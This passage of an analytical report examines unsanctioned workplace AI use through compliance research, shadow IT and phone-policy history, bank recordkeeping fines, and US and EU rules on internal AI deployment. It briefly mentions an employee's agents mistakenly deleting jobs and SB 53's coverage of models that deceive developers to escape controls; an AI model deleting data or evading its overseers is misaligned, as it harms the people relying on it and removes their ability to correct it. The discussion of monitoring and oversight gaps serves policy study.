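*Seeing the forest and the trees*, by Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, combined 25 quantitative studies of compliance with security policies and sorted the 105 factors those studies measured into 17 categories. It found that employees' attitudes, norms and beliefs were important, while rewards and punishment had a relatively weak link with compliance. General security policies were associated with better compliance than specific ones, such as rules on antivirus software.

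These are associations, and people who already follow the rules may report better attitudes because they do. A weak link also doesn't mean there is no link. But the result fits the interviews, in which people wanted to protect information but broke rules that got in their way. It also favours explaining to staff why a record matters over only threatening them.

The formula multiplies the chance of getting caught by the severity of punishment, so it treats them as equally important, but employees may not. *Do it OR ELSE !*, a study of one organisation with a strong security programme, found that the perceived severity of sanctions affected people's intention to follow policy, but the perceived certainty of sanctions did not. If that held for AI tools, better detection would add little deterrence by itself. However, this finding concerns intentions rather than behaviour, and Siponen, Soliman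 and Vance (2021) argue that research on deterrence in information security rests on assumptions that researchers should examine directly.

Kirlappos and colleagues also point out that when many people break a rule, an employer has too many to discipline, and threats it doesn't carry out deter nobody. Large fines have pushed banks to act on unrecorded messages, but fining a firm works differently from warning an employee.

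Sanctions can also reduce what an employer learns. If staff who report their own AI use are punished as heavily as those who are caught, harsher punishment gives them less reason to come forward. An employer can avoid this by disciplining only people who knowingly put sensitive data at risk or evade a control, and by treating prompt self-reports more leniently.

### The model in which prohibition fails

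*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) presents a model in which prohibition leaves risk close to the baseline. Canale and Soulis cite the model against relying on prohibition alone, but its finding was not measured in any workplace.

The model has five levels of governance and seven types of technical control. Its main measure of the remaining problem is the share of existing AI risk frameworks' coverage that an employer can't enforce when staff use their own accounts. At the lowest level this is about 0.77, partly because Bello and Hastings assume that only a quarter of the frameworks' normal coverage still works on personal accounts. Technical controls then reduce it:

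gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × share of the seven controls in use)

| Level | Technical controls in use | Share of the seven | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | None, only a written ban | 0 | 0.77 |
| Awareness | Scans for where sensitive data is stored | 1/7 | 0.67 |
| Guardrails | Also data loss prevention and web filtering | 3/7 | 0.47 |
| Integrated | Also access brokers, checks on app settings, and identity controls | 6/7 | 0.18 |
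| Optimised | Also checks on cloud permissions | 7/7 | 0.08 |

Bello and Hastings define their baseline as prohibition without technical controls, so a ban alone leaves the gap unchanged in their model. The model has no term for how many people obey a ban or how many switch to their phones. It also can't distinguish a ban from no policy at all, since both would score zero. A company that enforced its ban with web filters and data loss prevention would score better, but only because of the software.

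Bello and Hastings state that their model is not empirical, and that its values are meaningful in direction and relative size but not as absolute measurements. The direction follows from the equation, which gives a smaller gap whenever an employer adds a control, and the relative sizes depend on parameters they chose. The model is a reasonable way to organise a discussion about controls, but it is not evidence that bans fail. Better reasons to doubt bans are that people have other devices and still have the same deadlines.

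### When a ban makes sense

A ban can push some AI use out of sight, which matters more if the employer could have prevented harm by seeing it. Suppose 100 employees paste material into personal chatbots on company laptops, and a ban stops 70 of them while the other 30 switch to their phones. If the material is draft emails, the ban prevents little harm, and the employer can no longer see what those 30 people are doing. If it is medical records, each upload may be a breach as soon as it happens, and a log would only help document it. In that case the employer is better off with the ban, because it cuts the uploads from 100 to 30, even though the employer can't see the ones that remain.

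Bello and Hastings describe such a case from 2026, in which a community bank employee used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank considered this serious enough to report to the US securities regulator. In another 2026 case, a court ruled that attorney–client privilege did not protect legal strategy material a defendant had entered into a consumer AI assistant, and no later training or amnesty could restore that protection.

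A ban is therefore easiest to defend when it covers particular data rather than every use of a tool. Staff can remember a rule that patient records never go into a personal account, and it uses little of their compliance budget because most tasks don't involve those records. People who work with the records every day still need an approved tool, or they will remain under pressure to break the rule.

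The ban also needs controls on the data. After the incident, the bank blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. Blocking sites on company systems alone would not have stopped someone from using a personal device, but tighter access could have kept the customer list off it.

### Incentives at AI developers

Staff at AI developers probably have different reasons from other workers for using unmonitored tools, though this is an inference from studies of other workplaces and from what the companies disclose. If Microsoft's engineers, the closest comparison, are a guide, a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic loses little by admitting to AI use.

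Other deterrents may be stronger. A researcher who prefers a rival's model for some task may not want to tell the team that builds the competing one, and disclosing the preference could create a legal problem for the company under the rival's terms of service. Delay may matter even more. A one-week review would be tolerable for an accountant who needs one chatbot for the whole year, but not for someone who builds a new agent for an experiment every few days. OpenAI's unmonitored "bespoke or local setups" fit that explanation, although the company has not said why its staff built them.

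Research on compliance suggests that staff who understand why monitoring matters should be more likely to comply with it. But someone who knows how agents work may also feel sure that her own is safe, and use safeguards she designed herself instead of the official ones. Threats are unlikely to change her mind, and she may be hard to replace. The most promising remedy for such staff is to make monitoring take none of their time, for example by automatically logging every new agent from the moment its builder requests access to a model.

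## What shadow IT and bring-your-own-device policies showed

Employers had to deal with unapproved computers, spreadsheets, cloud services and smartphones long before chatbots. That history shows how companies responded when they found such tools, and how some gave staff an approved way to use their own phones. It also produced a widely repeated claim about IT managers that has less support than its sources suggest.

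### From time-sharing to cloud services

Staff were building their own systems before they had personal computers. In the 1970s, some large companies gave employees time-sharing, which let many people use one central computer from their own terminals. *The Management of End User Computing* (Rockart and Flannery, 1981) describes how this worked at a multi-billion-dollar manufacturer it calls APEX. About 30 users there explained why they wrote programs in the language APL themselves or had a colleague do it. One programmer said that anyone who went to the official systems group faced "at least an eight month lead time" before development began.

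APEX had more than 3,000 time-sharing users. Their use grew by almost 25% a year, while the total data-processing budget grew by 10%. The company owned the computer, so it knew how much they spent but knew much less about what they had built. One employee maintained an undocumented model that produced the sales targets used to calculate salespeople's bonuses. Some departments had full-time programmers listed on the organisation chart as "financial analysts" or "market researchers".

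The personal computer let staff get the machine as well. In late 1981, employees at BankAmerica began buying PCs as office supplies because the data-processing budget had no money for them. The following summer, the purchasing department noticed unusually large orders from a computer shop. The bank then set aside a budget for small computers and standardised on the IBM PC. Other companies had lost count of their machines, and in November 1982 the trade magazine Datamation (1982) published a survey of corporate users titled "We're not really sure how many we have".

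Spreadsheets let people who couldn't program build their own models, but these often contained mistakes. *Exploring the Shadows* (Györy, Cleven and colleagues, 2012) cites an average error rate of more than 90% for spreadsheets that staff used instead of central systems, which presumably means that over nine in ten had at least one error.

The argument that strict control leads people to hide their use also dates from this period. *Managing Personal Computer Use* (Pyburn, 1986), a study of eight firms, warned that controlling PCs too tightly might force users "underground", while leaving them alone often led to poor applications. Rockart and Flannery had seen companies cut worthwhile projects when they clamped down on an earlier computing boom, and feared the same "dark age" for employees who built their own systems. Both warnings came from field studies of a few companies.

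By the 2010s, staff could rent software through a website, with no machine to buy and often nothing to install. A department could start with a small monthly fee and try several products before choosing one. Györy and colleagues interviewed IT managers, who named four common weaknesses in their own departments that led staff to go elsewhere: slow delivery, high upfront costs, systems that adapted poorly to the business, and no chance to try a prototype first.

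### What the review of 107 studies found

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review of 107 studies, says in its introduction that chief information officers (CIOs), who run IT departments, vastly underestimate the extent of shadow IT. It cites a news story on CIO.com for this. Canale and Soulis write that the review "concludes" this, but it is not one of the review's findings.

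TechCentral.ie's *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT* (2015) attributes the claim in its headline to Cisco, which makes network equipment. Cisco had analysed customers' network traffic between January 2013 and July 2015. According to Cisco's *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma*, IT departments estimated that their companies used 51 cloud services on average, when the true number was 730. The same post recommends that CIOs begin with a Cisco Cloud Assessment.

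Cisco expected the true number of services in use to pass 1,000 by the end of 2015 and to reach 20 times what IT departments estimated. CIO Dive reports later Cisco figures of 1,120 services against an estimate of 91. The number had passed 1,000, but the ratio had fallen from about 14 to about 12 rather than rising to 20.

Cisco's figures also don't weight services by use, so a file-conversion site that one employee visited once could add as much to the total as a sales system that a whole department relied on. According to CIO Dive, Andras Cser, an analyst at the research company Forrester, disagreed with Cisco's findings and said his own estimates of shadow IT averaged closer to 30% to 40%. If he meant the share of services unknown to the IT department, Cisco's figures imply more than 90%. CIOs probably did underestimate the number of cloud services in use, because the gap between their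 estimates and Cisco's counts is too wide for counting errors alone to explain. But the evidence comes from one vendor's customers, and citing the review adds no further evidence.

The review is more useful on the causes of shadow IT. It covers 107 works published between 2000 and 2018, most of them qualitative and 22 with no empirical data. Shortcomings in official systems came up in 41% of the works, as did a poor fit between the IT department and the rest of the business. Slow IT departments came up in 21%, and a lack of restrictions in only 12%. These percentages measure how often researchers discussed each cause, not how much shadow IT it accounts for.

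Unmet needs were a common explanation for shadow IT, but two studies in the review suggest that some people may simply have preferred another tool or not known the rule. In one, employees who used shadow systems found the official system just as useful as other employees did, so the researchers doubted that improving it would stop them. In the other, 80% of employees who broke their company's IT standards did not know they were doing so.

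### What happened to 27 shadow systems

Canale and Soulis also cite a study of what organisations did after they found a shadow system. The study covers 27 systems at organisations based in Germany and Switzerland and draws on 35 interviews, most of them from 2015 and 2016.

| What happened after discovery | Systems | Typical circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down without a replacement | 4 | Small, defective, and used for a task that mattered little |
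| Replaced by another system | 11 | Small and defective, but used for a necessary task |
| Kept, with the IT department in charge | 4 | Large, important and mostly sound, in a company with strict IT rules |
| Kept, with the business department in charge | 8 | Mostly sound, in a company with looser rules and a weak or distant IT department |

A defective system usually both ran on outdated or badly connected technology and depended on one person or supplier. A recycling company, for example, had fitted its trucks with computers that planned their routes. The platform soon became outdated and the software developer went bankrupt, so the company dropped the system. At an IT services firm, one employee had built a database for planning IT projects, and its unreliable data contributed to serious planning failures or near-failures. The firm replaced the database but involved its creator in work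 on the new system.

In 23 of the 27 cases, the organisation still had a system for the task afterwards. The study can't show how often companies respond this way, because it covers only systems that people were willing to discuss, and the researchers asked interviewees for cases they found revealing. But the study suggests that late discovery limits a company's options. Only two of the eight large systems were shut down or replaced, partly because other systems and many people's routines had come to depend on them.

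### Control-oriented and user-driven governance

Klotz and colleagues distinguish shadow IT from business-managed IT, which a department runs itself with the IT department's knowledge. Once a company discovers a shadow system, it can decide who should be responsible for the system's security, support and further development. The two departments can often share this work. The IT department might provide the platform and check security, while the business department designs the application.

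Györy and colleagues studied how far ten Swiss and German organisations let staff choose their own IT, and found three approaches. They did part of the research for Salesforce, which sells cloud software and had an interest in the subject.

In the control-oriented approach, the IT department approves and pays for everything, to keep risk low and share costs. One public body had dismissed two people that year for installing their own software. In the user-driven approach, staff choose their tools and are responsible for securing them, while the IT department protects the central systems. Only a university department with 150 users and three IT staff used this approach for nearly everything. In the user-oriented approach, which lies between the two, the IT department sets boundaries and lets staff choose within them. One company let its designers have Macs if they handled their own security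 and support.

Most organisations mixed these approaches. Nine of the ten controlled software centrally, but only one centrally controlled scripts and macros, the small programs that automate a task. That was a reasonable compromise when few employees could write a script that did much damage. AI agents can now write such scripts for anyone, so a company that kept the old rule would leave much more activity uncontrolled.

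The study didn't compare the number of security incidents under each approach, so it can't show which is safest. Klotz and colleagues consider a complete ban on shadow IT unreasonable because companies would lose its benefits, but they accept that a strict ban may suit critical processes and highly regulated businesses.

### How employers learned to accept personal phones

The compromise between control and choice went furthest with phones. Around 2009, Intel noticed that more of its employees were bringing their own smartphones, tablets and laptops to work and connecting them to the company network. Many companies at first refused to allow this because of the security risk. But employees who liked their own phones didn't want to carry a second one, and IT departments found it hard to refuse senior executives who wanted to use their new iPads. Bring-your-own-device (BYOD) policies, which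 let staff use their own phones or computers for work, became widely known in 2011.

Györy and colleagues describe how the government of Napa County, California, with about 1,300 employees, came to let staff use their own phones for work. Staff insisted on using them, although local, state and federal rules governed the data they handled. The county's security chief could enforce a ban or find a way to make the phones comply. He chose software that let staff reach the county's systems securely from any device. The county reportedly became more productive and saved money, but that account comes from a case study by the company that sold the software.

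Other employers used mobile device management, which puts the whole phone under the company's control. Depending on the phone and the settings, an administrator can require a passcode, list or block apps, and erase the phone remotely. This is uncontroversial on a company phone, but erasing a personal phone could delete an employee's family photographs along with the company's email. Employees objected to the loss of privacy and the inconvenience, and companies faced questions about liability when they wiped former employees' phones.

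A work container avoids much of this conflict. It is a separate, encrypted area of the phone that holds the work apps and their data. The employee signs in with a work account, and the apps connect to the company through a protected channel. The employer's rules apply only to the container. They can, for example, stop her from copying text from a work email into a personal app or saving an attachment with her private files. If she leaves the company or loses the phone, the employer deletes the container or its decryption key without affecting her own apps and photographs.

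An employee gives up less with a container than if her employer controlled the whole phone, so she would probably accept it more readily. The employer may benefit too, because someone who fears losing all her photographs might wait a day or two to report a missing phone, which gives a thief more time. These are inferences, however, and the objections to full device management are better documented than any effect of containers on enrollment.

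Containers also have limits. An offline phone can't receive the command to delete its container. A container can't stop an employee from photographing the screen with another phone, or from discussing business in a private messaging app, which has cost banks a great deal in fines.

### How common BYOD became and what it cost

In a 2018 survey, 17% of enterprises gave every employee a mobile phone, 31% gave out no phones and relied entirely on employees' own devices, and 52% did some of each. Many companies had once refused to let employees use their own devices for work, but within about a decade the practice had become normal.

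The savings are less certain, because an employer saves money only if reimbursing staff, managing their phones and supporting them costs less than buying and running company phones. Of the organisations with a BYOD policy, 89% paid staff something towards their phone costs, at an average of $36 a month, or $432 a year for each employee, before the cost of management software and support. A California court has also ruled that employers must reimburse staff they require to use their own phones for work.

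In a survey by the research company IDG, more than half of 1,600 senior managers who buy IT and security products reported serious security violations involving personal mobile devices. Without a matching figure for company phones, this result can't show that BYOD made employers less secure.

Employees did not always switch to their own devices when allowed to. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted a bring-your-own-device policy in 2012, but many of its employees kept their government BlackBerrys. Some worried about the bills, and others had no suitable phone of their own.

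### What carries over to AI

The history supports treating unsanctioned AI use as a sign of what staff need. The APEX programmers who avoided an eight-month wait were in much the same position as an analyst who has to summarise a file by the afternoon. If an employer finds 50 people using a personal chatbot to translate documents, it should probably supply a translation tool. But some employees will prefer the chatbot they use at home even if the company's is just as good.

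An employer also has to find a tool before it can make most decisions about it. This applies directly to the scripts and agents that staff leave running, but less well to chats. The recycling company could still examine its routing system after finding it, and BankAmerica's PCs were still on people's desks. When an employer learns that someone used a free chatbot in March, there may be no conversation left to examine and no system to take over. The employer can still offer an approved tool, which makes later conversations visible but does not recover the old ones.

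The most useful lesson from BYOD may be that an employer can oversee work on an employee's phone without managing the rest of the phone. With a container, an employee can read work email on her own phone, and the company still has the messages on its server. A company AI workspace can work the same way. If the insurance analyst can open it on her phone, her employer keeps a record of the conversation. An employer that allows the workspace only on office laptops gives her a reason to use her personal account whenever she is away from her desk.

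### Where the analogy fails

An employer can delete a work container from a phone, but only an analyst or the provider can delete a client file from her personal ChatGPT account. If she leaves the company, the file may stay in her chat history for years. Personal cloud storage created the same problem in the 2010s, so this problem separates AI from BYOD phones more than from shadow IT in general. A container can block the analyst from pasting a work document into a chatbot outside it. She could still retype the important parts, though few people would retype a long file.

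Agents differ from earlier shadow systems in how they behave and in how many people can build with them. A spreadsheet macro repeats the steps its author gave it, so someone who inspects it can usually work out what it will do next. An agent chooses its steps as it runs and may choose different ones next time. The employer therefore needs a record of what the agent does, in addition to the kind of inspection it might give a newly discovered database. A container could limit the data an agent reaches, but an agent inside it with the employee's permissions could still delete files or send messages.

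Canale and Soulis argue that in classic shadow IT, employees acquired tools that others had made, whereas agents let them build their own. Some staff, such as the APEX users, were already building their own systems in 1981. But Rockart and Flannery estimated that only about 10% of time-sharing users developed programs for their own needs, while 70% to 80% only ran programs that others had written. Agents let this much larger group build programs too. Canale and Soulis cite a 2026 McKinsey survey in which almost one in three respondents said their employer had decided against buying software because coding agents could produce it in-house.

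Finally, shadow IT usually began when an employee bought, installed or built something, but an AI feature can appear in software that the company approved years ago, as the managers of Australian infrastructure complained. There may be no purchase or new program to find, and heavy use may show only that the vendor placed the button prominently. Most remedies for shadow IT deal with employees' choices, but here the vendor chose to add the feature. An employer can require vendors by contract to announce new AI features and leave them off until someone has reviewed them.

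## Legal duties to keep records, and the penalties for unrecorded messaging at banks

Employers usually break no law by failing to keep workers' ChatGPT conversations. But US law already required banks to keep business messages when their staff started sending them on personal phones. Since December 2021, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) have together fined financial firms about $3.4 billion over off-channel communications, which are business messages sent through channels the firm does not record. The SEC regulates securities markets, and the CFTC regulates derivatives such as futures and swaps.

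### The duty to keep business messages

The SEC requires a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for clients or for itself, to keep every communication it sends or receives relating to its "business as such" for three years. Investment advisers must keep messages for five years, but only those on certain subjects, such as recommendations and orders to buy or sell.

The duty to keep a message depends on its subject, whatever device or app carried it. A text about a bond sale from a trader's own phone is as much a record as an email from her office account. Banning personal apps doesn't satisfy the rule. According to the SEC's order, staff at the investment bank Qatalyst broke the firm's own policies by texting about business, but the firm had still failed to keep the records. Firms must also supervise their staff reasonably, so a firm can breach a second duty if its managers ignore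 such texting.

### How regulators found the messages

The first large case was against JPMorgan's broker-dealer. The SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021) describes how, from at least January 2018 to November 2020, employees often discussed securities business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email. The firm kept none of these messages. Employees did this openly within the firm, and managing directors and other senior supervisors, whose job was to enforce the firm's communications policy, did the same on their own devices.

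During those years the SEC also sent JPMorgan subpoenas and requests for documents in other investigations. The firm often answered them without searching employees' phones. It later admitted that this had delayed the SEC's access to evidence for long periods and sometimes prevented it permanently. Investigators reading the firm's answers would have had no sign that anything was missing.

The JPMorgan findings led the SEC to investigate other broker-dealers, in a sweep that Faegre Drinker's *16 "At One Blow"* (2022) says began in September 2021. According to the SEC (2022), the firms collected messages from the personal devices of a sample of their staff, including junior and senior investment bankers and traders. The sample showed that employees at all 16 firms had routinely done business by text, with supervisors and senior executives taking part, and that the firms had not kept most of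 the messages.

Oversight coverage is hard to measure because a firm's archive contains only the messages it captured. Sampling phones addressed this problem by also showing the messages the archive had missed. An employer could in principle ask a sample of staff to show their personal chatbot histories, although chats are easier to erase than texts, which also remain on other people's phones.

### The penalties, and the discount for coming forward

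JPMorgan paid $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the CFTC for recordkeeping violations involving WhatsApp messages, according to FX News Group's *CFTC, SEC fine JPMorgan $200M for WhatsApp messages, recordkeeping violations*. In September 2022, 16 firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion. Eight of them, including Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Barclays, paid $125 million each. The CFTC's penalties in that round totaled $710 million, according to Shearman's *SEC And CFTC Orders Concerning Electronic Communications*.

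By November 2024 the SEC (2024) had charged more than 100 firms, over 70 of them in the previous fiscal year. Its final count since fiscal year 2022, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), was 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties. One action can name several firms. JPMorgan and the 16 firms charged in 2022 account for more than half of the $2.3 billion. The CFTC had imposed more than $1.1 billion in penalties in over 20 actions by September 2024, according to Mersinger's *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Settlement With Piper Sandler* (2024).

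Firms that reported themselves paid much less.

| SEC announcement | Self-reporting firms paid | Other firms paid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten firms, 2023 | $2.5 million | Two of them $8 million and $8.5 million |
| 26 firms, August 2024 | $5.5 million, $4.5 million and $1.6 million | $16.6 million on average |
| Qatalyst, September 2024 | Nothing | Not comparable |
| 12 firms, January 2025 | $600,000 | Mostly $4 million to $12 million |

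The 2023 figures come from the SEC's announcement, and the August 2024 average is calculated from the $392.75 million total in Seward & Kissel (2024). The January figures come from Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues* (2025). Qatalyst's senior leaders had sent some of the messages, and the practice had continued after the SEC announced its first cases in 2021. The SEC still imposed no penalty, because the firm had reported itself, cooperated and taken substantial steps to comply.

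The discounts for self-reporting may have been smaller than they look, because the firms that came forward could have been smaller or had fewer unrecorded messages to report. The average penalty in August 2024 was $3.9 million for a firm that reported itself and $16.6 million for one that did not. Taking those averages at face value, a firm would expect to save money by reporting itself only if it put its chance of being caught above about 23%. That chance probably looked high during a sweep that had already reached dozens of firms. An employee offered an amnesty for AI use would likewise weigh the consequences of disclosing it against the chance and consequences of being caught.

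### What the firms did to their staff

The SEC and CFTC charged firms in these cases and left most employee discipline to the firms. The settlements in 2021 and 2022 required each firm to hire a consultant, whose review had to cover how the firm dealt with employees who broke the messaging policy. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that Morgan Stanley had docked individual bankers' pay, in some cases by more than $1 million, based on how many messages they had sent, their seniority and whether they had been warned before.

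There is no public total for such penalties, and no firm has published how many people it disciplined, so it is hard to say how much of the punishment reached the people who sent the messages. Shareholders bear most of a fine on a bank. The fine can still change what staff do if it leads the bank to install new software or cut bonuses, though a trader may notice only the bonus cut.

### Whether the fines were out of proportion

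Several commissioners at the SEC and CFTC objected while the cases were still under way. Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, two of the SEC's five commissioners, protested that the agency was demanding perfection and wanted it to write a rule instead of bringing cases, according to Private Equity Law Report's *SEC and CFTC Commissioners Call Out Impossible Standards and Ulterior Motives*. Law360's *SEC's Uyeda Criticizes 'Astonishing' Texting Probe Fines* reports that Uyeda called the fines "astonishing" given the absence of investor harm. They also objected to other settlement terms. Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) notes that nearly all the firms had to admit the conduct, which is rare in SEC settlements, and that most had to pay for an independent consultant over several years.

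Two CFTC commissioners dissented from the agency's 2024 case against the brokerage Piper Sandler. Mersinger feared it would send the message that "everything is a business record", whatever the law says. Pham (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Action*, went further and argued that the agency had no evidence that the firm had broken the CFTC's record-keeping rules. In Pham's view, the CFTC was copying an SEC case about securities, which were outside its jurisdiction.

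The dissenters have a good point about how the SEC set the amounts. Eight very different banks each paid exactly $125 million in 2022, which is hard to explain if the penalties were supposed to reflect the number of missing messages or the damage they did. A penalty of several million dollars could also be much harder for a small firm to bear than JPMorgan Chase's was for it. JPMorgan's combined $200 million was roughly a day and a half of its 2021 profit of about $48 billion.

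The case for the fines is weaker when it rests on harm to investors, because nobody can check what a missing record contained. When JPMorgan answered a subpoena without searching its traders' phones, the SEC could not tell whether the missing messages were harmless or evidence of fraud. Investigators did read the messages they recovered from the sampled phones, but the settlements were about record-keeping and supervision. If fraud had been common in those messages, they would probably have led to more fraud cases. The fines are easier to defend as a penalty for obstructing investigations than as compensation for any known loss.

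### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The SEC's last large group of settlements came in January 2025, a week before the change of president. Uyeda then became acting chairman, and Paul Atkins later succeeded him. In April 2026 the agency disowned the whole campaign in an unusually self-critical release, reproduced by CLS Blue Sky Blog. The release groups the 95 off-channel actions with some of the previous leadership's cryptocurrency and dealer cases, and concludes that they found no direct investor harm and misallocated the agency's resources.

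The CFTC's penalties also fell. Mondaq's *Reaching the Finish Line* describes six settlements in 2025 over supervision, record-keeping and similar failures, with combined penalties of $8.3 million for ten firms. That is about 1% of what the CFTC collected in the September 2022 round. The agency also published a table showing how much a firm can reduce its penalty by reporting itself, cooperating and fixing the problem.

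In October 2025 SIFMA, which represents brokers and banks, asked the SEC in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* to narrow the types of message that firms must keep and to create safe harbours, which would protect firms from penalties if they had taken certain steps. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, made a similar request for advisers in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026), which calls the earlier penalties "vastly disproportionate". The SEC put two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October 2026, one of them to clarify or remove the phrase "business as such", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). Neither proposal seems to have appeared by early December.

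For now, the duty to keep records stands, and FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers under the SEC, still enforces it. Sullivan (2026) makes this point to accountants in *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not*. In October 2025, FINRA fined the online broker Ally Invest $850,000 for failing to keep more than 22 million messages, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*. Technical errors caused that loss, so Ally's case resembles the gaps in Anthropic's compliance interface more than it resembles a trader's WhatsApp account. A firm that loses messages by accident still breaks the rule, so firms have a reason to test their archives as well as watch their staff.

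### Whether bankers changed their behaviour

The cases clearly changed firms' spending and policies. Firms hired consultants and promised better controls. By late 2024 the SEC was also saying that more firms across the securities industry were self-reporting violations of all kinds. It is much less certain that traders now send fewer business texts from their own phones.

The number of firms charged doesn't show whether the penalties reduced unrecorded messaging. Each settlement covers conduct from years earlier, and the SEC charged so many firms in 2024 because it had widened its search to advisers, credit rating agencies and others. Falling penalties don't show it either, because the largest banks settled first. The Qatalyst case is direct evidence that some senior people kept sending unrecorded messages after the JPMorgan case made headlines.

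If a bank's archive holds more texts after it buys an approved messaging app, that shows staff use the app, but not that they use WhatsApp any less. The best test would be to repeat the SEC's method and sample the phones of similar staff at the same firms two or three years later. The consultants may have done something similar in their reviews, but their reports are confidential under the settlements.

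Firms probably reduced off-channel messaging, at least among people whose bonuses were at stake, because the risk of discovery rose sharply between 2021 and 2024 and the approved alternatives improved. This is an inference from incentives, and no published measurement supports it. It is unclear how long any improvement will last now that the SEC has said it regrets the cases.

### Which AI rules assume that a company knows what its staff use

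No AI law creates a comparable duty to keep every AI conversation. The main rules require companies to assess risks, publish policies, report incidents or keep certain logs, and most are written as if the company knows which AI systems its people are using.

| Rule | Who it binds | Position of unsanctioned use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Unclear for the developer's own models; rivals' models fall outside the internal-use provisions |
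| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The same as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Unclear; depends on what auditors examine |
| White House auditor commitments | Six companies that agreed to them | Unclear; the standards are still to come |
| EU AI Act, duty to keep logs | Employers that use high-risk AI systems | Largely outside, because the duty stops at logs the employer controls |
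| EU AI Act, AI literacy | Developers and employers | Unclear |
| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data | Covered whenever the use involves personal data |

None of these rules specifically exempts unsanctioned use. When they don't cover it, this is usually because of how they define an AI system, a log or an incident.

### State laws for AI developers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws place their strictest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a very high threshold of computing power. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared the two laws with the EU's rules and a proposed federal act, and found their provisions on internal use nearly identical.

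Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, but they cover internal use separately. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review those assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, and send the state a confidential summary of them every quarter. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

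An engineer at such a company might run an unapproved agent on the company's own model, outside its logs. The law does not exclude that use, and a risk assessment that ignored it would be incomplete. But nothing requires the company to log each session or look for sessions it has missed. If the engineer used a rival's model, even the duty to assess the risk would probably not apply, because the law's wording refers to the company's own frontier models.

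An incident like the deleted jobs at Anthropic could fall outside these duties. One employee's agents are unlikely to count as "extensive" use, though Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines the word. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death or injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, so a mistaken deletion would probably not qualify. Anthropic described the case in its August risk report, but a company might lawfully be able to leave such an event out of its public documents.

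SB 53 forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it is following its own framework, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that told the public it monitored all internal use, while its security team knew of large gaps, would risk violating this rule. A developer that had never looked for the gaps would have an easier defence. A bank, by contrast, breaks its record-keeping rule as soon as a required record is missing.

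The penalties for AI developers are also smaller. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York sets the same maximum for a first violation and a higher one for later violations. JPMorgan's penalty from the SEC alone was $125 million.

### Audits in Illinois and at the White House

An outside auditor could look for use that doesn't appear in a developer's own logs. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028.

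Voluntary audits may come sooner. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know the standards they will be audited against.

Neither arrangement guarantees that anyone will search for unsanctioned use. An auditor who starts from the company's inventory of AI systems will miss every system not listed there. A better test, suggested by the SEC's sweep, would be to choose 50 researchers at random, ask them to go through the AI tools they had used in the past week, and compare their answers with the logs. This would give a rough measure of oversight coverage, which no AI developer has yet published for its whole workforce.

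### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in the rules as of January 2026. They wrote about what regulators can see inside a company, but each weakness is worse when the company can't see its employees' AI use either.

The scope of the rules is often uncertain. The EU AI Act appears to cover a system that a developer puts into service "for own use", and Kwon and Casper argue that the Act's research exemption is too narrow to protect a company that uses AI to speed up its commercial work. The proposed federal act defines developers broadly but defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on unsafe deployment would not apply to a model that stayed inside the company.

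A second weakness is that most of the rules require checks only at intervals, while internal systems change continuously. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February, training it on new data and connecting it to more tools. By March it may be able to do far more, but if the company classes each change as minor, no duty to disclose has arisen. The example assumes that someone at the company decides whether each change matters, which doesn't happen when an employee connects an agent to a new database without telling anyone.

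The last gap is a lack of information. Regulators often have to know that a system exists before they can demand documents about it, and a purely internal system has no customers, reviews or complaints that might reveal it. New York's law requires large developers to register, which identifies them but not the systems they run internally. Both states receive summaries of risk assessments instead of the underlying data, and neither has an independent way to verify them. In Europe, a developer must supply a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market.

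Insiders could fill some of this gap. SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, and protects those whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a colleague's unlogged agents might not qualify. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law. The SEC, by comparison, pays whistleblowers for information, and gave 48 of them about $60 million in total across all its cases in fiscal year 2025.

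### A proposal for rules inside the company

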